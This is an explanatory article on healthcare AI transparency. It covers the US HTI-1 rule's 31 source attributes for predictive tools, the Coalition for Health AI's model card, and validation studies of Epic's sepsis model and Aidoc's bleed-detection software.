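# "Nutrition labels" for healthcare AI: the US HTI-1 rule and the Coalition for Health AI model card

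## Why regulators wanted a label on hospital prediction software

The software American hospitals use for patient records increasingly includes predictive tools, which are statistical models that estimate from a patient's record how likely the patient is to deteriorate, develop an infection or return soon after discharge. In December 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies record software, released a rule known as HTI-1. It requires developers of certified software to disclose 31 items about each predictive tool they supply, and people in the field soon called the list a "nutrition label" for AI. In 2024 the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-led group, drafted its own voluntary label, the model card, which includes much of the same information. The federal requirement has applied since January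 2025 and ends in late December 2026 under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5.

### How a sepsis alert works

Sepsis is an uncontrolled response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. It accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018, Epic Systems, a leading vendor of hospital records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model to detect the condition, and hundreds of hospitals began using it.

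The tool uses data that staff enter during routine care. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medications and procedures among the current version's inputs. Every 15 minutes, the software calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the data then in the record. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Each health system picks a threshold, and when a patient's score crosses it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). A low threshold catches more cases but interrupts staff more often.

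The first version of the model used penalized logistic regression. In its general form, this method gives each input $x_i$ a weight $w_i$ and combines them as

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

The developer finds the weights by fitting the formula to records of past patients whose outcomes are known, rather than by writing rules such as "a fast pulse plus a fever means sepsis." A penalty on large weights makes the model less likely to pick up chance patterns in that group. Because the weights come from these records, the quality of the score depends on whose records the developer used and what the developer counted as sepsis.

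### What happened when hospitals tested it

External validation means testing a model on patients or places whose data were not used to build it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's tool this way at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They reviewed the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

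The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model reached 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and still missed 1,709 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was therefore 33%, and the same counts imply that only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. Of the 843 patients it caught, 183 did not receive antibiotics on time, and these are the patients an alert might have helped.

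Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute, IHPI. One of the study's authors told the institute that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis differently, and Epic relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically useful. Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, though the threshold they used, 6, was within the company's recommended range. The objection has limited force. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold.

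Later tests of the same version also found problems. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median lead time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas, so the model typically gave no advance warning. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A Michigan team told Michigan Engineering it suspected that some of the model's inputs may encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. The first version, for instance, used antibiotics as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

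These results are now partly out of date because Epic has rebuilt the model. It began work in February 2021 and released the new version to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Dutta and colleagues date the release to November). Version 2 replaces the regression with many decision trees, adopts the international consensus definition of sepsis, and lets each health system retrain the model on its own patients' data.

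The new version of the sepsis model is clearly better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the new version to its own data. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis, and staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours.

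Even the headline AUC depends on how evaluators count predictions. Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version 2 on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.86 when they judged each patient by their highest score, but fell to 0.62 when they judged predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what clinicians experience. The hourly analysis also found about 24 false alerts for every true one. Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 for live predictions, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

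A buyer could have learned from a document that the developer's figure was based on billing codes, which patients supplied the training data, and whether anyone outside the company had tested the model, although no document could have given Michigan its local AUC in advance. Dutta and colleagues note that Epic makes full details of version 2's development available to its customers. But when disclosure is voluntary, the vendor decides how much to disclose and to whom.

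### Who could require disclosure

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some software, but much decision support software falls outside that review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded from the legal definition of a device certain software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. It was unclear how that test applied to a model with hundreds of learned weights. In April 2023, the trade publication Healthcare Dive described the regulation of algorithms as historically a gray area, until FDA guidance in 2022 extended the agency's oversight to more of this software, including tools that suggest a specific diagnosis or treatment.

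In practice, oversight depended largely on who made the tool. Forbes' *InnovationRx* described a system with no central clearinghouse, in which the FDA authorizes certain commercial products, such as the heart monitor in the Apple Watch, while algorithms from health record vendors such as Epic fall under ONC. But ONC does not review those algorithms. "We are not regulating the AI-enabled tools themselves," Micky Tripathi, then its head, told Forbes.

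ONC does have leverage over the record software around the tool. Its certification program is voluntary, but hospitals and physicians must use certified systems to take part in certain payment programs of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), as FedScoop's *Regulations to govern use of AI in health records* explained in June 2023. Few vendors can do without certification, because their customers would be shut out of those programs. When HHS, the health department, announced HTI-1, it cited ONC survey data from 2021 showing that 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians' offices had certified record systems. The Wall Street Journal's *Medical AI Tools Can Make Dangerous Mistakes* concluded that certification functions like industry regulation.

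Decision support was already part of the certification program. Three ONC officials, Marchesini, Everson and Smith, traced the requirement back to 2010 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2023). They noted that it is part of the "Base EHR" definition, a core set of record functions that CMS payment policy refers to. A vendor therefore could not easily drop decision support to escape new duties. The certificate has only ever covered the record software's ability to support such tools, not the tools themselves.

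Under the older version of this requirement, certified software had to let users see only four "source attributes" of a decision support tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists them as a bibliographic citation, the developer, the funding source, and the release and revision dates. These are reasonable disclosures for what ONC now calls an evidence-based decision support intervention, a tool that follows written rules, often from clinical guidelines. If an alert tells a doctor to check kidney function before prescribing a drug, the doctor can find the reasoning in the cited source. ONC calls software like the sepsis model a predictive decision support intervention (predictive DSI), which supports decisions with a model that learned relationships from training or example data. Such a tool may have no guideline to cite. For the Epic Sepsis Model, a vendor could have filled in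 all four items without disclosing anything about the training patients, the definition of sepsis or the AUC.

### Where the "nutrition label" came from

ONC's proposed version of HTI-1, released on 11 April 2023, itself mentioned algorithm "nutrition labels" as a use for the disclosed information, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *ONC Proposes Sweeping Health IT Certification Program Requirements* (2023). The next day, Tripathi told ONC's advisory committee that some people thought of this as a "model card type of approach or nutrition label type of approach", according to ONC's *Health Information Technology Advisory Committee Meeting Transcript* (2023). By June he was endorsing the idea himself, telling FedScoop that there should be "a standardized nutrition label for an algorithm". He gave the example of a user in San Juan, Puerto Rico, who learns that an algorithm was trained on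 data from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota and asks whether it suits the patients at hand.

Tripathi also told the committee that ONC's proposal was meant to give users information so they could judge for themselves whether a tool fitted their circumstances, not to evaluate algorithms for safety or quality.

The model card, the other half of Tripathi's remark, comes from machine-learning research. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every released model to come with a short document describing its intended uses, how its developers had evaluated it, and how well it performed for different groups of people, so that readers could see a poor result for one group even if the average was good. The idea reached medicine quickly, and by 2020 a team at Duke University had published a one-page "Model Facts" label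 for a sepsis tool. Marchesini and colleagues cited Mitchell's paper in their slides on the proposed rule and treated model cards and algorithmic nutrition labels as the same thing.

The food label is a demanding standard, though. Five features make it work:

- It is mandatory. Most packaged foods must carry a Nutrition Facts panel, whether or not the numbers flatter the product.
- It is uniform, so a shopper can hold two boxes side by side and compare the same nutrients in the same units.
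- It is quantitative: grams and milligrams leave little room for adjectives.
- It is visible at the moment of choice. When the FDA (2025) proposed an additional box for the front of the package, it wanted shoppers to see the information while deciding whether to buy or eat the food.
- It is open to checking, since any laboratory can buy the same can of soup and measure the salt.

A nutrition label is an awkward model for a predictive tool, even when disclosure is compulsory. ONC's proposal did not prescribe a layout or, as Marchesini and colleagues explained, particular performance measures, so two vendors could each report accurate numbers that a buyer could not compare. The moment of choice is also hard to identify, because a hospital committee may choose a tool long before a nurse or doctor has to decide whether to believe one of its alerts. Checking the label requires thousands of patient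 records and an agreed definition of the illness, as well as the tool itself.

Numbers are the hardest part of the label because a model's accuracy changes with the patients, while a can of soup contains the same amount of salt everywhere. In the four-system study of Epic's second version, the threshold score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could have missed far more cases than it expected or overwhelmed its staff with alerts.

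## What the federal rule made developers disclose

HTI-1 requires vendors to disclose the 31 items and explain how they manage the risks of the predictive tools they supply, but it sets no minimum accuracy for those tools. The rule took effect on 11 March 2024, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Notice*, and vendors had until the end of that year to comply.

### Which tools the rule covers

ONC defines a predictive DSI as technology that supports decision-making by using algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data" to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The published rule does not distinguish between these technologies by purpose, level of risk or who built them.

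The LACE+ readmission score is a simple case. It estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital from the length of the stay, how urgent the admission was, other illnesses, recent emergency visits and a few other facts. Its developers derived the formula from past patients' records, so it is probably a predictive DSI, and ONC (2024) names it as an example in a guide for developers.

A reminder that a patient with diabetes is due for an eye examination is not a predictive decision support intervention (DSI) if it follows a written guideline. When the software shows the reminder to clinicians during care, ONC treats it as an evidence-based DSI, which has only 13 source attributes. Four carry over from the older requirement, and the other nine cover whether the tool uses race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances or health assessments.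 The category depends on where the tool's rule came from, which a clinician may not be able to tell from the screen. The SOFA index, a score for organ failure, is probably not a predictive DSI because experts agreed on its point values rather than learning them from data.

A language model that drafts clinical notes is probably covered, because it supports decisions about what to document. ONC reasoned that evaluators can readily assess a language model's accuracy, because the model learns to predict the next word in a text and the text itself provides the right answer. That argument is weak for medical notes, since a model can predict words well and still record a symptom the patient never mentioned. ONC conceded that testing for the particular use "may also be beneficial".

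The developer decides whether its own tool meets the definition. ONC publishes examples but does not assess specific products.

### The 31 source attributes

The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), groups the attributes into nine categories. "Validity" means roughly how well the tool's output matches reality, and "fairness" concerns whether it works equally well for different groups of patients. ONC does not prescribe a measure for either.

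| Category (number of items) | What the developer discloses | What a hospital can learn | Items the developer may mark unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output (4) | Contact details, funding source, the value the tool produces, the type of output | Whom to call, and what the number on the screen means | 0 |
| Purpose (4) | Intended use, patients and users, and whether the tool informs, augments or replaces a decision | Whether the tool suits its wards and staff | 0 |
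| Cautioned uses (2) | Tasks, situations and populations to avoid; known risks and limitations | Where to leave the tool switched off | 0 |
| Development and inputs (4) | Who was in the training data, which of the nine personal variables the tool uses, how representative the data were, and their relevance to the intended setting | Whether the training patients resemble its own | 0 |
| Fairness process (2) | The approach to fair output and to reducing bias | What the developer tried, though not whether it worked | 0 |
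| External validation (4) | Where the test took place, who ran it, on which patients and how | Whether the tool has worked elsewhere, and who checked | 4 |
| Performance measures (5) | Validity and fairness in data from the training source and in outside data; studies of patient outcomes | How accurate the tool is, and whether it has helped patients | 3 |
| Ongoing maintenance (4) | How the developer monitors validity and fairness, and results in local data | Whether the tool works on the hospital's own patients | 2 |
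| Updates (2) | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance | How long a known fault could last | 2 |

Developers may mark 11 of the 31 attributes unavailable, and the software must show users that the information is missing. These 11 include four of the six validity and fairness results, two from outside data and two from local data. The two results that developers must always provide come from the same source as the training data, where a model is likely to perform best. If this rule had applied in 2018, the vendor of a sepsis model could have complied without any test at an outside hospital.

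ONC also lets a vendor state that a required description is unavailable and cannot be recreated, for example if it uses a formula from the medical literature and has no access to the original training data. For a language model that takes in only free text, the vendor may state that variables such as race and language were not in the training data. That could mislead readers, since clinical notes often mention a patient's race or language.

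ONC has also shortened the list of personal data in practice. It no longer requires certified software to support the data elements for sexual orientation and gender identity, citing Executive Order 14168.

### One score, from vendor to ward

If a record vendor supplies a readmission score as part of its certified product, the vendor must write the entries in plain language. This is true even if it licensed the score from another company, because ONC takes "supplied by" to mean that the vendor has accepted stewardship of the tool and accountability for it. The same requirement applies to a score built by the vendor's subsidiary.

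The software must make the entries available to "a limited set of identified users" at the hospital. The hospital chooses these users, who might be administrators, some front-line clinicians or both, so a nurse who sees the score every day may not have access to its label. According to HIMSS, the entries can appear on the screen itself, behind a click or through a link. ONC leaves the format to vendors and their customers.

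Selected users can also change the entries and add new kinds of entry. In ONC's example, a hospital tests a tool when it installs it and again three months later. The vendor does not know about the second test, so the hospital needs to replace the old local result itself. The vendor is not responsible for the accuracy of these edits, but if it learns of a new result, for instance from a fairness test at a customer's site, it must update its own entries.

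If the hospital instead buys its readmission score from a start-up, the record vendor must let the hospital switch the score on and must provide fields for all 31 attributes, but it does not have to fill them in. This holds even when the score runs on data from the vendor's software and appears inside it. The start-up has no duty under HTI-1 either, unless a certified vendor includes the score in its own product. ONC had proposed requiring the software to indicate when attributes from other parties were missing, but it dropped that requirement, as Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports, so the hospital could end up with 31 blank fields and no warning.

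### Risk management and what certification checks

A vendor must also carry out intervention risk management for each predictive DSI it supplies, which means analyzing risks to the tool's validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, and taking steps to reduce them. For the readmission score, those steps might include a procedure for switching it off if staff use it for a purpose it wasn't designed for. The vendor also needs governance policies, including rules for how it acquires, manages and uses data.

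ONC suggests frameworks, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's, but requires none of them. It lets vendors apply more rigor to some tools than to others and choose how much detail to publish. Vendors must post a summary of how they handle risk at a web link that anyone can open without preconditions. This summary is the only part of the disclosure that the rule makes public. The 31 attributes, including the performance results, go to selected users at each customer.

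Certification adds little outside scrutiny. ONC authorizes private certification bodies to review record software. For this requirement, ONC's instructions tell them to verify that the "developer attests conformance", meaning that the vendor formally declares that it complies. They must also review the risk management summary before issuing a certificate. The process has no test tool or test procedure and does not require anyone outside the company to recalculate accuracy figures, so a hospital that reads an AUC of 0.85 on a label is relying on the vendor's word.

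### Why accuracy is harder to label than calories

Even an honest and correct figure can mislead a hospital whose patients differ from the developer's. Consider a tool with 80% sensitivity for some condition and 90% specificity, which means that it correctly leaves 90% of patients without the condition unflagged. If $p$ is the share of patients who have the condition, then

$$\text{share of alerts that are correct} = \frac{0.80\,p}{0.80\,p + 0.10\,(1-p)}$$

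In a hospital where 5% of patients have the condition, 50 out of every 1,000 are ill. The tool flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 who are not ill:

$$\frac{40}{40 + 95} \approx 30\%$$

In a hospital where only 1% have it, 10 out of every 1,000 are ill. The tool flags 8 of them, along with 99 of the other 990:

$$\frac{8}{8 + 99} \approx 7.5\%$$

The second hospital gets about as many false alarms as the first but far fewer true cases. About one alert in three at the first hospital is for a patient who is sick, compared with about one in 13 at the second. Both hospitals use the same tool and could have received the same label.

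Three attributes might show the second hospital that the developer worked with sicker patients: the intended patient population, the criteria for including patients in the training data, and the relevance of those data to the intended setting. The external validation entries would show what kind of hospital had tested the tool. The most useful entry is validity in local data, provided that someone has run a local test and reported the share of correct alerts.

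But none of the 31 attributes specifically requires that share, or the frequency of the condition in the test data. A vendor could report only the AUC, which would be the same at both hospitals in this example. If the label gives sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold, a hospital that knows how common the condition is among its own patients can calculate the share itself. That estimate may still be too optimistic, because sensitivity and specificity can also change from one hospital to another, as the tests of Epic's sepsis model showed.

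### What vendors and doctors objected to

ONC's April 2023 proposal listed 14 source attributes for predictive tools, and the final rule lists 31, according to Akin Gump's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation*. But the final rule requires vendors to document only the tools they supply. The proposal covered predictive tools that certified software "enables or interfaces with", which would have included many products from other companies.

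That change responded to the record vendors' main complaint. In *The Undue Burden of ONC's HTI-1 On Providers, HIT Developers*, David Bucciferro (2023), chair of the vendors' trade group, the EHR Association, argued that record systems mostly deliver alerts that others create, and he wanted the FDA or the health department to regulate the creators instead. He also warned of duplicated work, since several vendors buy decision support content from the same suppliers and each would have to document it. Under the final rule, a vendor is no longer responsible for tools its customers build or buy elsewhere, but two vendors that include the same outside product must still each provide the entries.

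Vendors also disliked the definition. Michael Blackman, chief medical officer of the record vendor Greenway Health, called it "overly broad" in Healthcare IT News' *EHRA takes issue with HTI-1's burdens, competing requirements*. Other commenters wanted ONC to cover only clinical decisions or high-risk tools, or to exempt hospitals that build tools for their own use. ONC declined to add these limits to the definition. It argued that software for scheduling or supplies can also affect care, and that the limits would create different requirements for tools that fall into more than one category. It tightened the wording, replacing "training or example data" with "training data", but acknowledged in the published rule that the new version was "not markedly different". Hospitals that build their own tools still got most of what they wanted, because the rule does not require them to fill in the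 attributes.

FedScoop's *HHS maintains deadline for AI transparency requirements in new tech certification rule* reports that ONC kept the AI deadline of 31 December 2024, which Bucciferro had called unrealistic, but extended others, including the one for a new standard set of patient data. Stephanie Jamison, who by then chaired the association's executive committee, accepted that the final rule was narrower but said 12 months was still too short to develop, test and install the changes. Jamison (2024), in *Concerns and Uncertainty In the Wake of Sweeping HTI-1 Rule*, asked ONC to delay enforcement for six to 12 months and complained that vendors had no compliance guide. ONC published its detailed resource guide the next month, which left vendors about seven months to apply it.

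Developers also worried about trade secrets. ONC responded that the public risk summary need not reveal code, how the developer tuned the model, or how it selected individual inputs. This protects the model's design, and hospitals rarely need those details to judge whether a tool suits their patients, but it also lets vendors keep their summaries vague.

The American Academy of Family Physicians, which represents more than 129,600 family doctors and medical students, was more supportive. AAFP (2023) told ONC that doctors need enough information to judge whether the data behind a tool are relevant to their own patients. It said it would strongly support a standard product label for predictive tools, with contents agreed through a national process. It feared that large mandatory data requirements would cut doctors off from useful tools whose makers lacked the data, including tools built by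 hospitals and practices themselves. The "unavailable" option and the exemption for tools that vendors do not supply address much of that concern. ONC set the contents without waiting for a national consensus, but it described the attributes as a baseline on which industry groups could build model cards.

Some commenters feared that the extra information would overload users. The EHR Association considered a requirement for source information on every decision support tool in a record system too broad. It also wanted to collect feedback only on alerts that interrupt clinicians' work, since clinicians take no action on passive ones. The academy asked ONC to postpone the feedback requirement, arguing that improving safety takes much more than collecting comments. ONC kept the source information requirement but let hospitals restrict who sees the information. It required a feedback function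 only for evidence-based tools that the software actively presents during care, and clinicians don't have to use it.

ONC addressed liability less directly. Jamison wanted measures to hold the original developers of AI accountable for problems linked to their technology once it is inside certified software. The academy did not raise the issue in its comments on decision support. ONC clarified that vendors are not responsible for attributes of tools they did not supply, or for entries that customers change. But the decision support requirements do not settle who is legally responsible if a doctor follows a bad prediction and a patient is harmed.

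### How the rule compares with a food label

HTI-1 most resembles a food label in being mandatory, though only for tools that certified vendors supply. Drummond Group's *Unveiling Progress* notes that a vendor only has to support predictive tools, not provide them, so it can avoid the paperwork by supplying no tools. Every label has the same headings, but the final rule, like the proposed version, doesn't standardize the measures reported under them. At least two-thirds of the items call for descriptions, names or references rather than performance figures.

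Each hospital decides whether the clinicians who use a score can open its label. A hospital still choosing between products gets only the public risk summaries under the rule, so it has to ask each vendor for the rest. Checking the figures is also up to the hospital. It can test a tool on its own patients and record the result, but other hospitals will see that result on the vendor's label only if the vendor learns of it and updates the entry.

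## The Coalition for Health AI's voluntary model card

Under HTI-1, a hospital that is still comparing products has to ask each vendor for its label. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) designed its Applied Model Card mainly for that buyer. Developers can complete the card for any AI product with a specific use in healthcare, whether or not the product comes with certified health record software.

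### Who runs the coalition

According to Health IT Analytics' *Coalition for Health AI Releases Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, CHAI began in March 2022 with members including Johns Hopkins, Duke, the Mayo Clinic, Google and Microsoft, and with the FDA and ONC among its federal observers. It relaunched as a nonprofit in March 2024 under Brian Anderson, a former family doctor. CHAI's *Who we are* reports nearly 3,000 member organizations, including 218 health systems. Industry makes up 75% of members, and about a quarter of those are startups.

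Founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement Fierce Healthcare obtained for its early 2026 investigation, *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. One startup told the outlet that some young companies share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. CHAI's director of strategy and policy also lists support from foundations such as the California Health Care Foundation (Orr-Ewing, 2025).

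The coalition has fewer than ten staff, according to CHAI's *Building Trust, Together* (2026), so its members do much of the drafting. CHAI's full instructions for the card (2024) credit 19 people: four from the coalition, five from health systems, two from research centers and eight from companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and the imaging company Aidoc. None is listed with a patient organization.

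### From draft to registry

CHAI announced the draft template on 18 October 2024 and showed a first completed card, by Aidoc, at its summit in Las Vegas the next day. Members received the draft in November, and on 9 January 2025 CHAI put an open version on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source* reports. Public comment ran from 22 November 2024 to 22 January 2025.

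Fox wrote in *CHAI launches open-source healthcare AI nutrition label model card* that the coalition expected to finish the design by the end of April 2025. Healthcare Dive reported that in March 2025 the coalition had not yet changed the draft and was still working out which fields generative AI needed. The coalition opened a test version of an online registry to founding partners in late 2025. The registry is now public, but CHAI's *Applied Model Card* page there still describes the card as a draft.

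### What the template covers

The model card's section titles are borrowed from consumer packaging. The instructions give the relevant HTI-1 clause beside many fields, so the overlap between the card and the rule is easy to trace.

| Part of the card | Matches in HTI-1 | What the card adds |
|---|---|---|
| Heading and summary | Developer's contact details | Release stage and date, version, countries where the product is available, regulatory approval |
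| Uses and Directions | Intended use, users and patients; whether the tool informs, augments or replaces a decision; uses to avoid | How to use the tool, and whether a person must oversee it |
| Warnings | Known risks and limitations | Known biases or ethical concerns, and a clinical risk level |
| Trust Ingredients: system facts | Output, training data, the nine personal variables, fairness process, maintenance and updates | Type of model, any foundation model it uses, security accreditations, aids such as confidence indicators |
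| Trust Ingredients: transparency | Funding source | Other companies' components, and whom the developer consulted |
| Key Metrics | External validation, validity and fairness results | A safety measure, and the developer's interpretation of each result |
| Resources | Studies of patient outcomes | Clinical trials, insurance reimbursement, patient consent or disclosure |

Developers will cover all nine HTI-1 categories if they follow the instructions, but could easily miss some of the 31 source attributes if they work only from CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024). For example, the blank form has a line for "development data characterization," but only the instructions specify race, language and the other personal variables.

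The additions are often useful to buyers. If a note-writing product runs on another company's language model, the developer should name that model and its version. Anderson told Fox that the card also has a section on the National Academy of Medicine's AI code of conduct, but the November template has no field for it.

Key Metrics is the most important section and the least standardized. Developers choose their own measures of usefulness, fairness and safety. For each of these three areas, they report a goal, a result, an interpretation, the type of test, the test data and the validation process. Like HTI-1, the template has no dedicated field for the alert threshold, how common the condition was in the test data or the share of alerts that were correct. Unlike HTI-1, it has no standard way to mark an answer as unavailable. It also has no section for the risk management that HTI-1 requires.

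### Aidoc's completed card

Aidoc's example describes BriefCase-Triage, software that checks head CT scans for signs of bleeding inside the skull. When it detects a possible bleed, it notifies a specialist, who can then read that scan sooner. The specialist still has to view the full images and make the diagnosis.

Aidoc's *CHAI Applied Model Card* gives buyers much practical information. The FDA cleared the product in 2022 for patients aged 18 and over. The data criteria specify scanners with at least 64 slices (a measure of how much a CT machine captures in one rotation), so a hospital with older equipment would know to ask questions. Aidoc developed and validated the model on more than 10,000 scans from 2015 to 2022.

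The main test used 220 scans from five US sites. Sensitivity was 96.15% and specificity was 94.83%. Those percentages fit a test set in which the software caught 100 of 104 scans with a bleed and wrongly flagged six of 116 without one. About 94% of its alerts in the test were therefore correct.

A hospital shouldn't expect that figure on its own wards, because almost half of the test scans showed a bleed. Suppose that 5% of a hospital's head scans do. Out of 1,000 scans, the software would catch about 48 of the 50 bleeds and wrongly flag about 49 of the other 950:

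$$\text{share of alerts that are correct} = \frac{48}{48 + 49} \approx 50\%$$

Aidoc lists this share, the positive predictive value, among the study's secondary measures but doesn't give the result. Its card also doesn't state how many of the 220 scans showed a bleed. A busy purchasing committee probably won't work that number out, though a careful reader could.

Aidoc found no statistically significant difference in performance by age, gender or location, but with only four missed bleeds and six false alarms across all the groups, the study could have detected only large differences. The company had no data on the race of the patients in the test. It still entered "None" under "known biases or ethical considerations," when "none found in a small test" would have been more accurate.

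Aidoc's model card reports notification time as its measure of safety. For bleeds that the software caught, it sent a notification after 33.5 seconds on average, compared with 267.6 seconds for an earlier device. The card does not show how much sooner doctors treated patients or whether more of them recovered. Aidoc entered "N/A" under clinical trials, though it links to a collection of more than 100 publications and conference presentations.

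The two available versions of the card also differ on risk. In the November 2024 draft, Aidoc explained that false alarms and missed bleeds could each take up radiologists' time, and that an outage could slow down radiologists who had come to rely on the software. The version labeled ICH-02-RT, the product version listed in the registry, instead refers readers to a user guide for further risks. A buyer who compares products by their cards alone would miss those risks.

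Aidoc completed the card in three or four hours using documents it had already submitted to the FDA. Many developers would find the card harder to complete. For example, a health record vendor may never have submitted its readmission score for FDA review, so it might not have similar documents.

### How hospitals are meant to use it

Hospital committees often have to choose between AI products based on marketing presentations and dense technical documents. With the card, a committee would start with the same kinds of facts about each product, rule out products that do not suit its patients or equipment, and question the remaining vendors about the gaps. Merage Ghane, CHAI's director of responsible AI, said that in a pilot the card led to "a productive first conversation" instead of a full sales pitch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards*.

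The hospital would then need to test the product on its own patients. The coalition's guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends local validation and continued monitoring, according to AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025). The card can help a hospital plan that test. With Aidoc's product, for example, the committee would want to count how many of the hospital's head scans show a bleed and how many alerts are correct.

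The card is less useful once a product is running. Vendors describe how they monitor it, but the template has no place for each hospital to record its own results over time. This omission may matter more than CHAI first assumed. Discussing a separate plan for testing laboratories, Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the coalition had expected doctors and nurses to care most about checks before purchase, but found they were more interested in monitoring after installation. The card also concentrates on the period before purchase.

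### Announced support and published cards

In March 2025, 36 organizations publicly backed the card. CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025) lists 12 health systems, 19 vendors and five other supporters, including the American Heart Association and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. The health systems included Kaiser Permanente, the Cleveland Clinic and Stanford Medicine. Epic and Oracle, which both sell hospital records software, were not among the vendors, although two Oracle employees had helped write the card.

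The announcement described these members as "supporting the rapid adoption" of the card. It did not commit vendors to publish a card for every product or hospitals to refuse products without one. Duke was the first health system to join the registry, but that does not mean it has used a model card to decide what to buy.

The registry's page about the card names one published example, Aidoc's, and does not give the total number published. CHAI's (2026) summary of its 2025 achievements gives figures for active work group members, event attendance and downloads, but not for completed cards. HL7 International's draft technical standard, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, also includes Aidoc's card as an example, which shows that other organizations can reuse the format.

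### Who checks a completed card

CHAI planned a mostly automated review. Its software would check that a card was complete and consistent with the instructions, including those based on HTI-1, and send incomplete cards back to the vendor. When the registry was announced, the coalition was still deciding what a person would do in the review. Ghane said the goal was to make sure that "everything is where it's supposed to be."

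That review can catch an empty field but not a false or flattering number. Fierce Healthcare described a place in the registry as a CHAI "stamp of approval" for correctly completing the card, and Healthcare Dive reported that the coalition wanted to help buyers choose between "validated AI products." A hospital could easily mistake either phrase for a judgment about accuracy.

CHAI had planned to fill this gap with a national network of about 30 "assurance labs" that would test products independently. Anderson said in October 2024 that two would be running by the end of that year. The plan collapsed in early 2025, and he later called it a misstep. In a smaller project announced that May, BeeKeeperAI would test heart failure models on data from two medical schools. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, an interview with Anderson, Hughes (2026) describes proving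 that tools work as the industry's biggest obstacle.

### Labels for clinicians and patients

Duke's 2020 Model Facts label is older than CHAI's model card and simpler to reuse. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* explains that the institute wrote the first label for clinicians using its Sepsis Watch tool and later added fields to cover the 31 source attributes. Anyone can adapt the Duke label, even commercially, if they credit its creators. The license on CHAI's November 2024 documents bars commercial use and the distribution of modified versions, which is awkward for a form meant for vendors.

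Patients want different information. For the University of Michigan's *AI Tool Label*, researchers held five discussions with 159 participants, who ranked privacy, health equity, and safety and effectiveness highest among ten possible items. Participants also asked who would be liable for harm and whether the tool would affect their costs. One of the ten items was whether a patient could opt out. CHAI's template does not cover this directly, but it has a field for patient consent or disclosure, where Aidoc entered "N/A."

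The Michigan label is easy to read partly because it leaves out the evidence. Its mock-up, for a fictional cancer detection product, includes the claim that the tool "reduces errors in diagnosis" but gives no error rate. Under health equity, it lists measures such as audits and diverse training data but gives no results for any patient group.

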